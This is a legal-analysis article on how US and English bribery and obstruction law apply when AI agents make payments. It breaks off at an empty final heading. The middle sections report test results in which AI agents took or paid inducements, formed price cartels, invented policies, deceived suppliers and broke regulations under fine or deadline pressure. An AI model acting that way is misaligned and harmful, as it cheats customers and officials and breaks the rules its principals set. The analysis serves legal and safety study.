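# Bribery and obstruction law when AI agents pay or are offered inducements

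## Bribery and obstruction law, and software that can pay

Bribery is the crime of giving or offering something of value to sway a person who has a duty to decide honestly. Taking the bribe is also a crime. Obstruction of justice is interference with courts, investigations and other official proceedings. Both offenses are old, and legislators wrote them for people, who form intentions and know what they are paying for. Companies now hand some of their dealings to AI agents, software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or payments, with little human input. An agent that can negotiate with a customs broker and settle the invoice can also pay a bribe. Whether anyone has then committed a crime depends on how the law defines each offense.

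### The parts of a bribe

Almost every bribery statute requires a giver, something of value, a recipient who owes somebody a duty, and a corrupt purpose that ties the payment to that duty. The main US federal statute on domestic officials is section 201 of title 18, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*. It applies to "whoever" corruptly gives, offers or promises anything of value to a public official, directly or indirectly, with intent to influence an official act. An official act is a decision or action on a matter that may come before that official. An official who corruptly asks for or takes a bribe commits a matching offense, and both offenses carry up to fifteen years in prison. A lighter offense, with a maximum of two years, covers a gift "for or because of" an official act. It differs mainly in state of mind, since it requires no proof that the giver meant to influence the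 act.

Payments to officials of other countries fall under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA). According to Jenner & Block's guide *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the authorities read the statute's phrase "anything of value" broadly. Enforcement cases have involved a honeymoon for an official's daughter and student internships for officials' relatives, and the statute sets no minimum amount. An offer or promise is enough, even if no money changes hands. But the payer must act "corruptly", which means voluntarily and intentionally, with a bad purpose. The legislative history refers to payments meant to induce officials to misuse their position. One federal court accepted that a payment made under true extortion lacks this purpose, citing Congress's example of paying an official "to keep an oil rig from being dynamited". A payment that an official demands for a contract or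 for entry to a market is still a bribe.

The UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010* covers bribes to private employees as well as officials, provided that their work carries an expectation of good faith or impartiality, or puts them in a position of trust. The test is what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect. For work done under foreign law, a court must disregard local custom unless that country's written law permits or requires it. The giver commits the general offense in section 1 if they intend the advantage to induce or reward improper performance, or know or believe that merely accepting it would be improper. Section 6, which covers bribes to foreign public officials, requires the giver to intend to influence the official in that capacity and to win or keep business or a business advantage, but not to intend improper performance. It defines a foreign public official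 as "an individual", and this wording matters when software makes an official's decisions.

### The parts of an obstruction offense

Obstruction law protects a process, whereas bribery law protects a duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice* (2014) defines obstruction as impeding governmental activities and describes many federal statutes on it. The most general ones cover interfering with court, congressional or administrative proceedings, and tampering with witnesses or retaliating against them. Section 1512, the witness-tampering statute, applies to congressional, judicial and executive proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Congress*.

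Obstruction statutes differ in their details, but they typically require an act aimed at a proceeding or investigation and done with a corrupt purpose. Whether an act is obstruction depends mostly on that purpose. An employee who deletes old files to keep them from a grand jury commits a felony, but one who deletes the same files on the normal schedule, unaware of any inquiry, does not commit obstruction.

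Section 201 also makes it a crime to pay witnesses with intent to influence their testimony or keep them from appearing, but it allows lawful witness fees, travel costs and a reasonable fee for experts. Its penalties are in addition to those in several obstruction statutes, so a single payment can support both bribery and obstruction charges.

### Guilty act and guilty mind

Criminal lawyers divide these elements into the actus reus, which is the wrongful act (the offer, the payment, the deletion), and the mens rea, which is the state of mind the offense requires, such as intent or knowledge. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practicing lawyers, explains that most crimes require both. Most ordinary US statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly", which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not necessarily that it was against the law. Some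 require that the defendant acted "willfully", which means also knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A person who helps with someone else's crime is generally liable only if they acted with the purpose of making it succeed, and knowing about the crime is not enough.

When a human pays a bribe, the act and the state of mind belong to the same person. When an AI agent makes the payment, the people whose minds a court can examine may have set the agent up months earlier and never heard of the payee.

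The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example from financial services. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements, and it sends them without an employee checking them. The offense of misleading investors requires knowledge or recklessness, and the knowledge must be a person's. The Commission thinks it may be difficult to show that the company knew of statements it never checked. Recklessness may also be difficult to show if the risk had looked remote and the company had tested the system carefully.

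A bribery case would be harder to prove, because section 1 of the Bribery Act requires intention, knowledge or belief on the giver's part, and recklessness is not enough. If the giver is a company, the case also depends on attribution, the legal rule by which an act or state of mind counts as the company's own.

### Why an AI agent cannot be a defendant

Prosecutors cannot charge the agent itself. The bribery offenses apply to "whoever" or to "a person", and the general definitions at the front of the U.S. Code extend both words to individuals, corporations, partnerships and other associations. Software is not on the list. The list is arguably open because the definition uses the word "include", but everything on it is either a human being or an organization that human beings run.

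The position is the same in English law. The Law Commission says that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, adopted the same premise in a statement that covers private law but not criminal law. The law firm Freshfields dates the statement to 7 July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that, as a consequence, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system's actions as such. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that another person committed, and an AI system is not a person in law.

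The word "agent" can cause confusion here because in law an agent is ordinarily a person who acts for another, the principal. In US contract law, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers that definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. The Act treats the program only as a means of making a contract, not as a party to it. A contract does not fail merely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract is supposed to bind.

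Some US states now exclude AI from legal personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws passed in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah between 2022 and 2024, and criticizes such laws as premature and too categorical. According to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, a bill from Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel would also confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability. California already has a similar rule for civil cases. As Baker McKenzie describes it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still contest causation and foreseeability. Even where such rules stop a defendant from blaming the software, a prosecutor must still prove mens rea by showing what some person intended or knew.

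Scholars have also asked whether software could meet the tests for guilt if the law let it stand trial. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, examined the required act, state of mind, and mental capacities that responsibility presupposes. They also discussed the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that two artists gave a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market. Its purchases included ecstasy tablets. Swiss prosecutors seized the exhibits but charged nobody.

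### How agents come to hold payment authority

That bot, a 2014 art project, had payment authority, meaning it could move money without a human approving each payment. As of late 2026, banks and card companies sell this capability.

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a stored credential, such as a saved card number or account login that it can use at checkout. *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes arrangements with increasing levels of automation. In the most common one, the software finds the product and fills in the order, and the user approves the payment. In the next, the user sets conditions in advance, such as a target price, and the software buys when they are met. In the most automated, the user states only a goal, and the agent chooses and executes the transactions. Payments law has generally assumed that a person decides at the moment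 of payment, which does not happen in this last arrangement.

AI agents can now spend company money with corporate cards. Mercury, a US financial technology firm, issues Agent Cards. A human creates the card and sets its budget, permitted merchants and spending categories. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that the agent then completes purchases without approval for each one. The card declines anything outside the rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Ramp, a competitor, issues similar cards through Visa, and the trade publication The Paypers describes a Corpay product that lets agents generate controlled virtual cards themselves. Visa supplies digital tokens that replace the real card number and says it has connected agents from more than 100 partner companies to its network. Software with the right key can also send money from a digital wallet,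 an account sometimes held in cryptocurrency, directly to a payee who does not accept cards.

These controls limit how much an agent spends, where, and on what category of purchase. They mostly don't check why a payment is made, though some newer payment protocols attach a signed record of what the user allowed. A bribe labeled as a handling fee would go through if it were below the limit and paid to an approved logistics vendor.

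It is hard to say how many companies let AI agents make payments, because the published surveys measure related but different things. An American Express survey of 513 financial decision makers, cited in PYMNTS's *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time*, found that 52% use AI to manage expenses, but that mostly means detecting fraud and reading receipts rather than making payments. In a Visa survey covered by The Paypers, 53% of business decision makers said they would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms with other AI agents. Consumers in the same research were warier. Chain Store Age's *Visa* article reports that six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval. The products are on the market and businesses are interested, but none of these figures shows that unsupervised payment is already routine.

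Automation does not always loosen control over spending. Out-of-policy spending events fell 62% over two years at companies that use agents to manage expenses, according to Ramp's own data, which PYMNTS cites. But those agents were enforcing a written spending policy and had no delivery deadline to meet.

### The port example

The port example is fictional. It gives the different laws one set of facts to work on.

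A US-listed importer with a UK branch runs a logistics agent that makes 20,000 payments a year and may spend up to $5,000 at a time without approval. One shipment arrives at a foreign port without a required certificate, and the port holds it, which costs the importer $12,000 a day. The agent pays $4,800, less than the cost of ten hours' delay, to have the shipment released. No human at the company reads the exchange until the next quarter.

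The company had some warning, because the agent made 2 improper payments out of 2,000 in tests before release. At that rate, 20,000 live payments a year would include about 20 improper ones. An estimate based on two events is imprecise, though. Even if the tests resembled real work, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to roughly 72 improper payments a year.

The example comes in three versions, which differ in who or what receives the money:

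- **Version A:** The agent pays a human broker. The broker's message says that part of the fee goes to the port inspector.
- **Version B:** The agent pays the inspector directly, with no broker in between.
- **Version C:** An AI system makes the port's release decisions. The agent credits the $4,800 to that system's operating budget, and the system releases the shipment.

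## How AI agents behave in tests when they can pay or be paid

Researchers have tested AI models as payers and as decision makers who can be paid, the two sides of a deal like the one in the port example. Almost all of these tests were games or simulations with no real officials or money. The results differ widely between models.

### A game in which players can pay the leader

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, came closest to a direct test of bribery. They ran 4,320 games, each with five AI players and 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. The game multiplied the contributions and split the result equally among all five players. In the middle setting, each point contributed returned half a point to every player, including the contributor, for a total of two and a half. The group therefore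 did best when everyone contributed, but each player did better by free riding, which means keeping their own points while still receiving a share of what the others contributed.

One player is the leader throughout and may fine the others. Fined points leave the game rather than going to the leader. In two thirds of the games, players can also offer points to one another and to the leader, with a short private note. The leader accepts or rejects each offer before setting the fines, and taking a payment doesn't oblige the leader to fine the payer less.

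Leaders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were still lenient with free riders. The table gives the average fines these leaders imposed on them, in points, in games where players could not see each other's payments.

| Leader's instructions | Free rider offered nothing | Free rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximize the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
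| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The last row matters most for bribery law because a leader who must put the group first is more like an official than a leader told only to earn points, who owes the group no duty. The discount for paying was still about 70% in that row. Leniency alone would not prove disloyalty, since every fine destroys points that belong to the group, but that does not justify sparing only the free riders who pay.

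Players who paid the leader and were not fined for free riding went on paying and free riding in at least three quarters of cases. Players whose offers the leader turned down put more into the project in the next round. Allowing payments cut group earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions.

In groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members hardly ever offered the leader anything, and leaders generally imposed heavier fines on the few who did. These groups instead punished too much. When payments were possible, self-interested leaders raised fines even on members who had offered nothing, and group earnings fell 11.5%.

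### Why disclosure could make matters worse

In half of the games, all players could see everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's answers and the fines. This kind of openness, which anti-corruption policy often relies on, backfired in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups. Members offered leaders three to four times as much as before, and group earnings under self-interested leaders fell by a further 7.3%. This was probably because the record showed everyone that paying worked. It also showed honest members that free riders were benefiting from their contributions, but gave them no power to remove or punish the leader.

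Baltaji and Varshney then added a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round. GPT-5.6 Luna groups with this player earned 15.2% less with disclosure than without it under self-interested leaders, and 12.4% less under leaders with both goals. Their earnings stayed roughly level under leaders who put the group first. Haiku groups earned 4.5% to 8.6% less with disclosure, although their members still avoided paying. Seeing one player contribute nothing, even one who was fined for it, seems to have discouraged some of the others.

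Disclosure did help in one case, raising earnings by 9.1% in Haiku groups that had no planted cheat and whose leaders put the group first. Because the games disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing other players cheat from the effect of seeing the leader allow it. It also provides little evidence about disclosure to an auditor or a prosecutor, who can act on the record.

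### Simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play public institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, each with its own goals and powers. They set up three systems of government, which they call communist, socialist and federal. Each system is a simplified template with 21 to 28 institutions, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a comparison of real countries.

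A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts segment by segment. The study reports three measures, each of which counts the share of simulation runs with at least one qualifying segment:

- **Governance failure** covers any of 14 kinds of abuse that the judge rated as serious enough and was confident about. They include destroying records, which is closer to obstruction than to bribery.
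- **Core corruption** covers only eight of those kinds, among them bribery, extortion, embezzlement and favoritism.
- **Severe core corruption** also requires a severity score of at least 4 out of 5.

The rates of core corruption were high for most models:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
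| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that institutional structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time. The evidence for this is weak, because each cell in the table comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For GPT-5 mini, the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 97% under the communist template and 7% to 65% under the socialist one. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record under the socialist template is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

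The judge is another weak point. On a sample of 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82% of its corruption flags, and it caught 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are, if anything, too low. That is reasonable for single segments, but one flagged segment is enough to count a whole run as corrupt, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the transcript and can push the rates up. The judge may also flag corruption that the agents only describe. One example of bribery in its scoring guide is a line about fuel smugglers who bribe transport officers, which reads like an event in the story rather than something an agent did.

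### Agents that run a business for profit

The importer's logistics agent holds no office, but it has a commercial goal and a budget. Researchers have also tested agents in that situation. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. They had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, with $500 to start and the goal of maximizing profit. The agents had no instructions about whether to break rules.

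According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the AI agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel that collapsed when one discovered another selling below the agreed price. The agents also had to pay for their own computing, and some began to dismiss refund requests unread to save that cost. The article mentions no bribes. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate and says that the agents' reasoning logs can resemble mens rea, although their value as evidence of intent is a separate legal question. Soltes thinks the simplest answer may be to hold the supervising managers responsible. But if a human has to check every decision, the company loses much of the efficiency that led it to grant payment authority.

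Andon Labs also runs this kind of test as a public benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is an average over five simulated years, and some suppliers are adversarial. TechFeed reports that agents in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, can email each other, trade and send money. They therefore have the means to pay a bribe.

Newer models have not behaved steadily better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this Claude model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and performed worse as a business. Claude Fable 5 then resumed some of the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations.

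In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Some articles give $11,182 for Opus 5, but that is its average from playing alone. The agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody stepped in, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Supervision is about as loose in the port example, where no human at the importer reads the agent's messages until the next quarter.

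### When an agent treats a fine as a price

Unlike the vending agents, the 12 models tested in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had a rule to follow. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and was told that a state regulation required an environmental certificate from vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

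When the prompt gave only the rule, worded as a command, ten of the models always chose a certified vendor and another did so 96% of the time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the price difference between the two vendors, which made breaking the rule cheaper on average. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, but returned to 100% when the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit. Economists know this pattern from a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late.

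Five models stayed at 100% compliance under the small fine, as long as the rule was phrased as a command. With softer wording, the fine lowered compliance in more models. When the prompt only said that a regulation existed, the fine cut compliance from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance to 92%.

Deadlines reduced compliance more than anything else. With the softer wording and the small fine, every model's compliance rate dropped to 9% or lower when the user said the purchase was urgent. An instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. A held shipment that costs $12,000 a day puts an agent under the same kind of pressure.

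Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way and small differences between models mean little. The drop for Gemini 3 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. But the agents were buying toner under an environmental rule, and nobody in the experiment took a payment to bend it.

### How far the tests are from a real bribe

None of these experiments measures how often deployed agents bribe human officials. The researchers chose the incentives and, in several cases, told the agents to earn as much as they could, so an importer can't use the resulting rates to forecast its own agent's payments. It would need to test that agent with realistic brokers, limits and delays, as the company in the port example did with 2,000 trial payments.

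The experiments also leave out most of the legal setting. The instructions in Baltaji and Varshney's game never call a payment a bribe or say that it is illegal, and a model might refuse if they did. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that refuses a tool described as unfair may accept the same tool without that description. A legal warning would not guarantee refusal, however, since the purchasing agents broke a regulation stated in their own instructions. Real bribes are also rarely described as bribes. The broker in version A, for example, mentions the inspector's share but has no reason to call it a bribe.

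None of the studies and articles above documents a real bribe that an AI agent paid or accepted. The closest field evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Agents choose the machines' stock, prices and suppliers. This is real trade, but it gives the agents few opportunities to bribe an official. The Random Darknet Shopper bought illegal drugs with real money, but that is a different offense from bribery.

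The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened. The $4,800 would look like an ordinary shipping cost in the importer's accounts, and somebody would have to read the agent's messages to find out what the payment was for.

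## Attributing intent to a company when no human decided to pay

The easy case is a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to pay a bribe. Suppose the importer's logistics manager tells the agent to pay the port inspector whatever it takes to release the shipment, and to record the money as a handling fee. The manager has the intent even though the agent makes the payment. Under criminal law's innocent-instrument rule, a person who commits a crime through someone or something without a guilty mind is as guilty as if they had done the act themselves.

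English judges developed the rule for human go-betweens. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's small child gave the baby the fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. By the same logic, the manager could not escape liability by arguing that the agent found its own way to pay the inspector.

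The US federal version, section 2(b) of title 18, treats anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as a principal offender if the act would be an offense had that person or someone else done it directly. This wording suits cases involving AI agents because it doesn't require a second guilty person. Section 2(a), on aiding and abetting, applies only if somebody else has committed an offense, and software cannot commit one.

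But the innocent-instrument rule works only if some person had the required intent. "Get it released tonight, whatever it costs" may be a disguised order to bribe or a worried manager's permission to pay for overtime, and a prosecutor would have to prove it was an order to bribe. In the port example, nobody gave even that instruction. The agent used a general payment authority it had held since long before the port stopped the shipment. A prosecutor would have to find the guilty mind somewhere else and attribute it to the company.

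### Respondeat superior in the United States

A US company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees and agents commit within their role and partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court brought this rule, respondeat superior, into federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had refunded part of the published freight rate on sugar, usually 5 cents out of 23 per 100 pounds, to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping by water. Federal law banned such rebates, and the trial court fined the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent stockholders for a crime its board had never authorized. The Supreme Court replied that a company profits from such transactions and can act only through its agents and officers, so it should answer for what they knew and intended. The Court added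 that punishing only the individuals had failed to stop the rebates.

A company cannot avoid criminal liability by showing that it forbade the crime. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) concerned hotels in Portland, Oregon, that agreed to buy less from suppliers who refused to help fund a convention bureau. The manager and assistant manager of one hotel twice told its purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The purchasing agent threatened a supplier anyway, and later admitted acting out of personal pique. The court still held the hotel company guilty. The company had given the purchasing agent complete authority over whom to buy from, and the court said it could not clear itself with general instructions that it did not enforce "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

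That phrase could also describe an AI agent with a $5,000 limit and a quarterly review. Under *Hilton Hotels*, an importer would gain little from having put "never pay officials" in the agent's instructions. But weak enforcement in that case only defeated the company's excuse. The intent came from the purchasing agent, a human being who meant to make the threat, just as the railroad's managers meant to pay the rebates. The Ninth Circuit also noted that courts impose this kind of liability more readily under statutes that do not require specific intent. Bribery requires specific intent, which the antitrust offense in that case did not.

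In version B, the agent pays the inspector directly and nobody on the importer's side knows about the payment, so the rule has no guilty mind to transfer to the company. The inspector has one, but received the bribe rather than paying it. The policy behind the 1909 decision arguably still applies, since the importer profited and had delegated the power to pay. But the Court assumed that companies act only through people, so that every corporate act would come with a human state of mind, whereas the importer's software makes 20,000 payments a year without one.

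### Whether the broker is the importer's agent

Version A adds a human broker who knows what the money is for. If the broker is legally the importer's agent, a court can use respondeat superior to attribute the broker's intent to the importer, even if none of the importer's employees knew. The FCPA itself covers an issuer's agents as well as its employees.

Agency in this sense depends on consent and control. The company must show that it wants the other person to act for it, the other person must accept, and both must understand that the company is in charge. The Second Circuit applied this test to the FCPA in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022). An executive at one company in the Alstom group had helped hire consultants who bribed Indonesian officials to benefit a US company in the same group. The court upheld his acquittal on the FCPA charges because the US company had not controlled his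 work, even though he had worked closely with it.

Consent is probably the easier part to prove against the importer. The logistics agent cannot be an agent in law, but the importer authorized it to hire brokers and let it deal with them in the company's name. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that contract and agency law already bind a company that presents software as authorized to transact if the other side reasonably relies on that, and that the company cannot later object that the AI went too far.

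Control depends on the kind of broker. A customs broker who files the importer's papers, usually under a power of attorney, takes instructions from the importer and can lose the work. That looks like agency, and the importer hired the broker to get shipments released. A fixer who contacts the AI agent after the port has stopped the shipment, and names a price for its release, is more like an independent supplier, or even someone collecting for the inspector. US courts have sometimes held companies responsible for what their independent contractors did. In *United States v. Parfait Powder Puff Co.* (1947), a cosmetics company was guilty because its contractor had shipped an adulterated product, but that offense required no intent. The broker may also have lied about the inspector and kept all the money, in which case the only person with a guilty mind was cheating the importer.

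If the broker does count as an agent, the importer faces more risk under respondeat superior because its software used a middleman than if the software had paid the inspector directly. This is odd because compliance officers usually worry that a middleman will hide a bribe.

### The English rules

English law has been much slower to treat an employee's intent as the company's. *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's joint guidance with the Serious Fraud Office, says that vicarious criminal liability applies mainly to strict-liability offenses, which require no guilty mind. For other offenses, the courts developed the identification doctrine, which treats only the people who are the company's "directing mind and will" as the company.

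*Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971) shows how few people count as a company's directing mind. A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the marked-down packs and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defense if it had taken proper care and the fault was another person's. The House of Lords accepted that the store manager was "another person", because a manager of one shop among hundreds was not the company's mind. The doctrine could protect a company even when the suspects were its most senior executives. According to SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026), the prosecution of Barclays failed because authority over the deal in question belonged to board committees, so not even the chief executive and the finance chief were the bank's directing mind for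 that purpose.

The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers used funds under their control to buy a large stake in a listed company. The law required their employer to disclose the stake, but its board did not know about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should interpret the particular statute to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under this disclosure law, the knowledge of the person with authority to buy the shares counted, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by having an inattentive board.

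*Meridian* comes closer to covering an AI agent than any other English authority. If a court asked who had the importer's authority to make this payment, the natural answer would be the software. But Lord Hoffmann was choosing between human beings. His method lets a court look for knowledge further down the company's hierarchy, and in version B that search ends at the software, which is not a person and has no knowledge that the law recognizes. Prosecutors also cannot count on *Meridian* in a bribery case, because the Barclays judgment of 2018 reaffirmed the *Tesco* test for criminal liability.

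Parliament has since made it easier to attribute offenses to companies. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, a company commits any offense that its senior manager commits within actual or apparent authority. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the section replaces a 2023 provision that applied the same test to a narrower list of economic crimes. That list already included bribery, so the 2026 Act changes little for bribery cases. It matters more for obstruction because it adds offenses such as perverting the course of justice.

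The senior manager rule is in some ways harsher than the American one. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the crime need not benefit the company and that good compliance procedures are no defense. It is uncertain how courts will apply the rule. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version when the firm published its briefing in May 2026.

The Act, as quoted by the legal services firm rradar, defines a senior manager as "an individual who plays a significant role" in deciding how a substantial part of the company's activities is managed or organized, or in managing or organizing it. An AI agent that ran all of the UK branch's logistics might meet the rest of that test, but it would not be an "individual", a term that English statutes normally use for human beings.

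The broker in version A is an individual but doesn't manage any substantial part of the importer's business, so neither the identification doctrine nor the senior manager rule would attribute the broker's intent to the importer. Unlike a US prosecutor, an English one couldn't use that intent against the importer under these rules and would need section 7 of the Bribery Act, which covers failure to prevent bribery.

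### The people who released the agent

Before the agent was released, somebody at the importer saw that it had made 2 improper payments in 2,000 tests, and somebody approved the release. If the head of logistics approved it, they may well be a senior manager under English law and are certainly an employee under the US rule. But the company is liable only if the head of logistics committed the offense, and committing it requires more than taking a risk.

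A prosecutor might argue that this was more than a risk. At the rate in the tests, an agent making 20,000 payments is practically certain to make at least one improper one. Even at the low end of the plausible range, about 2 improper payments a year, the chance of at least one is about nine in ten. English law lets a jury find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain to follow from their actions, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Woollin* (1998), a homicide case.

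I don't expect a company's knowledge that some of its many payments will go wrong to establish intent. That knowledge is different from intending that a particular inspector should release a particular shipment in return for money. The usual comparison is with a large carmaker, which knows that some of its cars will kill people, though nobody calls that an intent to kill. Figures on how often payments go wrong are much better evidence of recklessness, which is not enough under section 1 of the Bribery Act. They may also matter for willful blindness under the FCPA, which has its own definition of knowledge.

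### Adding up what employees know

Several employees may each have known some of the facts. A test engineer knew about the improper payments, a logistics clerk knew that the port had stopped the shipment, and someone in accounts saw $4,800 go out. US prosecutors can invoke the collective knowledge doctrine, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees separately know.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks must report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The First Circuit approved the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among departments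 and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

The offense also required the bank to have acted willfully. To find this, the court relied on evidence of what employees had done and of the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, rather than simply adding together what employees knew. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), a civil case about carpets left in the rain, the D.C. Circuit read *Bank of New England* as allowing courts to add up facts but not wrongful intent. In 2009, in the government's racketeering case against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, the same court repeated that corporate guilt depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". A year later, in a case against the contractor SAIC, it refused to accept collective knowledge as proof of even the knowledge required by the False Claims Act, the statute on defrauding the government.

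In version B the doctrine fails at an earlier stage. The engineer, the clerk and the accountant together knew that the agent sometimes paid improperly, that a shipment was late and that money had left the account, but none of them knew that this money went to an inspector. That fact was only in the agent's messages, and employees do not know what is in a stored message that none of them has read. The doctrine fails in the same way in version A unless the broker's knowledge counts too. Even then, the prosecutor would be relying on the broker's own intent and would not need the doctrine.

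### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in a civil case about trading software, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its market price data. The exchange's software then forced some customers to buy ether from B2C2's trading program. They paid about 250 times the market rate because B2C2's programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when market data was missing. Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued in part that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 knew it, but no human at B2C2 had been watching.

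The majority decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the court could ask what the programmer had known and intended when writing the code, and whether that had changed before the trades. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, not to exploit other people's errors, so the court upheld the contracts.

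Looking to the programmer's intent works well for software that follows written rules. If a programmer at the importer had written a rule to pay the inspector whenever a shipment was held for more than a day, the rule would be excellent evidence of the programmer's intent. Nobody wrote such a rule for the logistics agent. Its developer trained a general model, the importer gave it a goal and a spending limit, and the agent generated the idea of paying the inspector while dealing with the port. If a court asked the programmers what they intended, they would say, probably truthfully, that they wanted shipments to arrive on time. The model's developer is also a separate company, so its engineers' knowledge would not ordinarily count as the importer's. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat programs that could be said to have a mind of their own.

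### Is there a gap?

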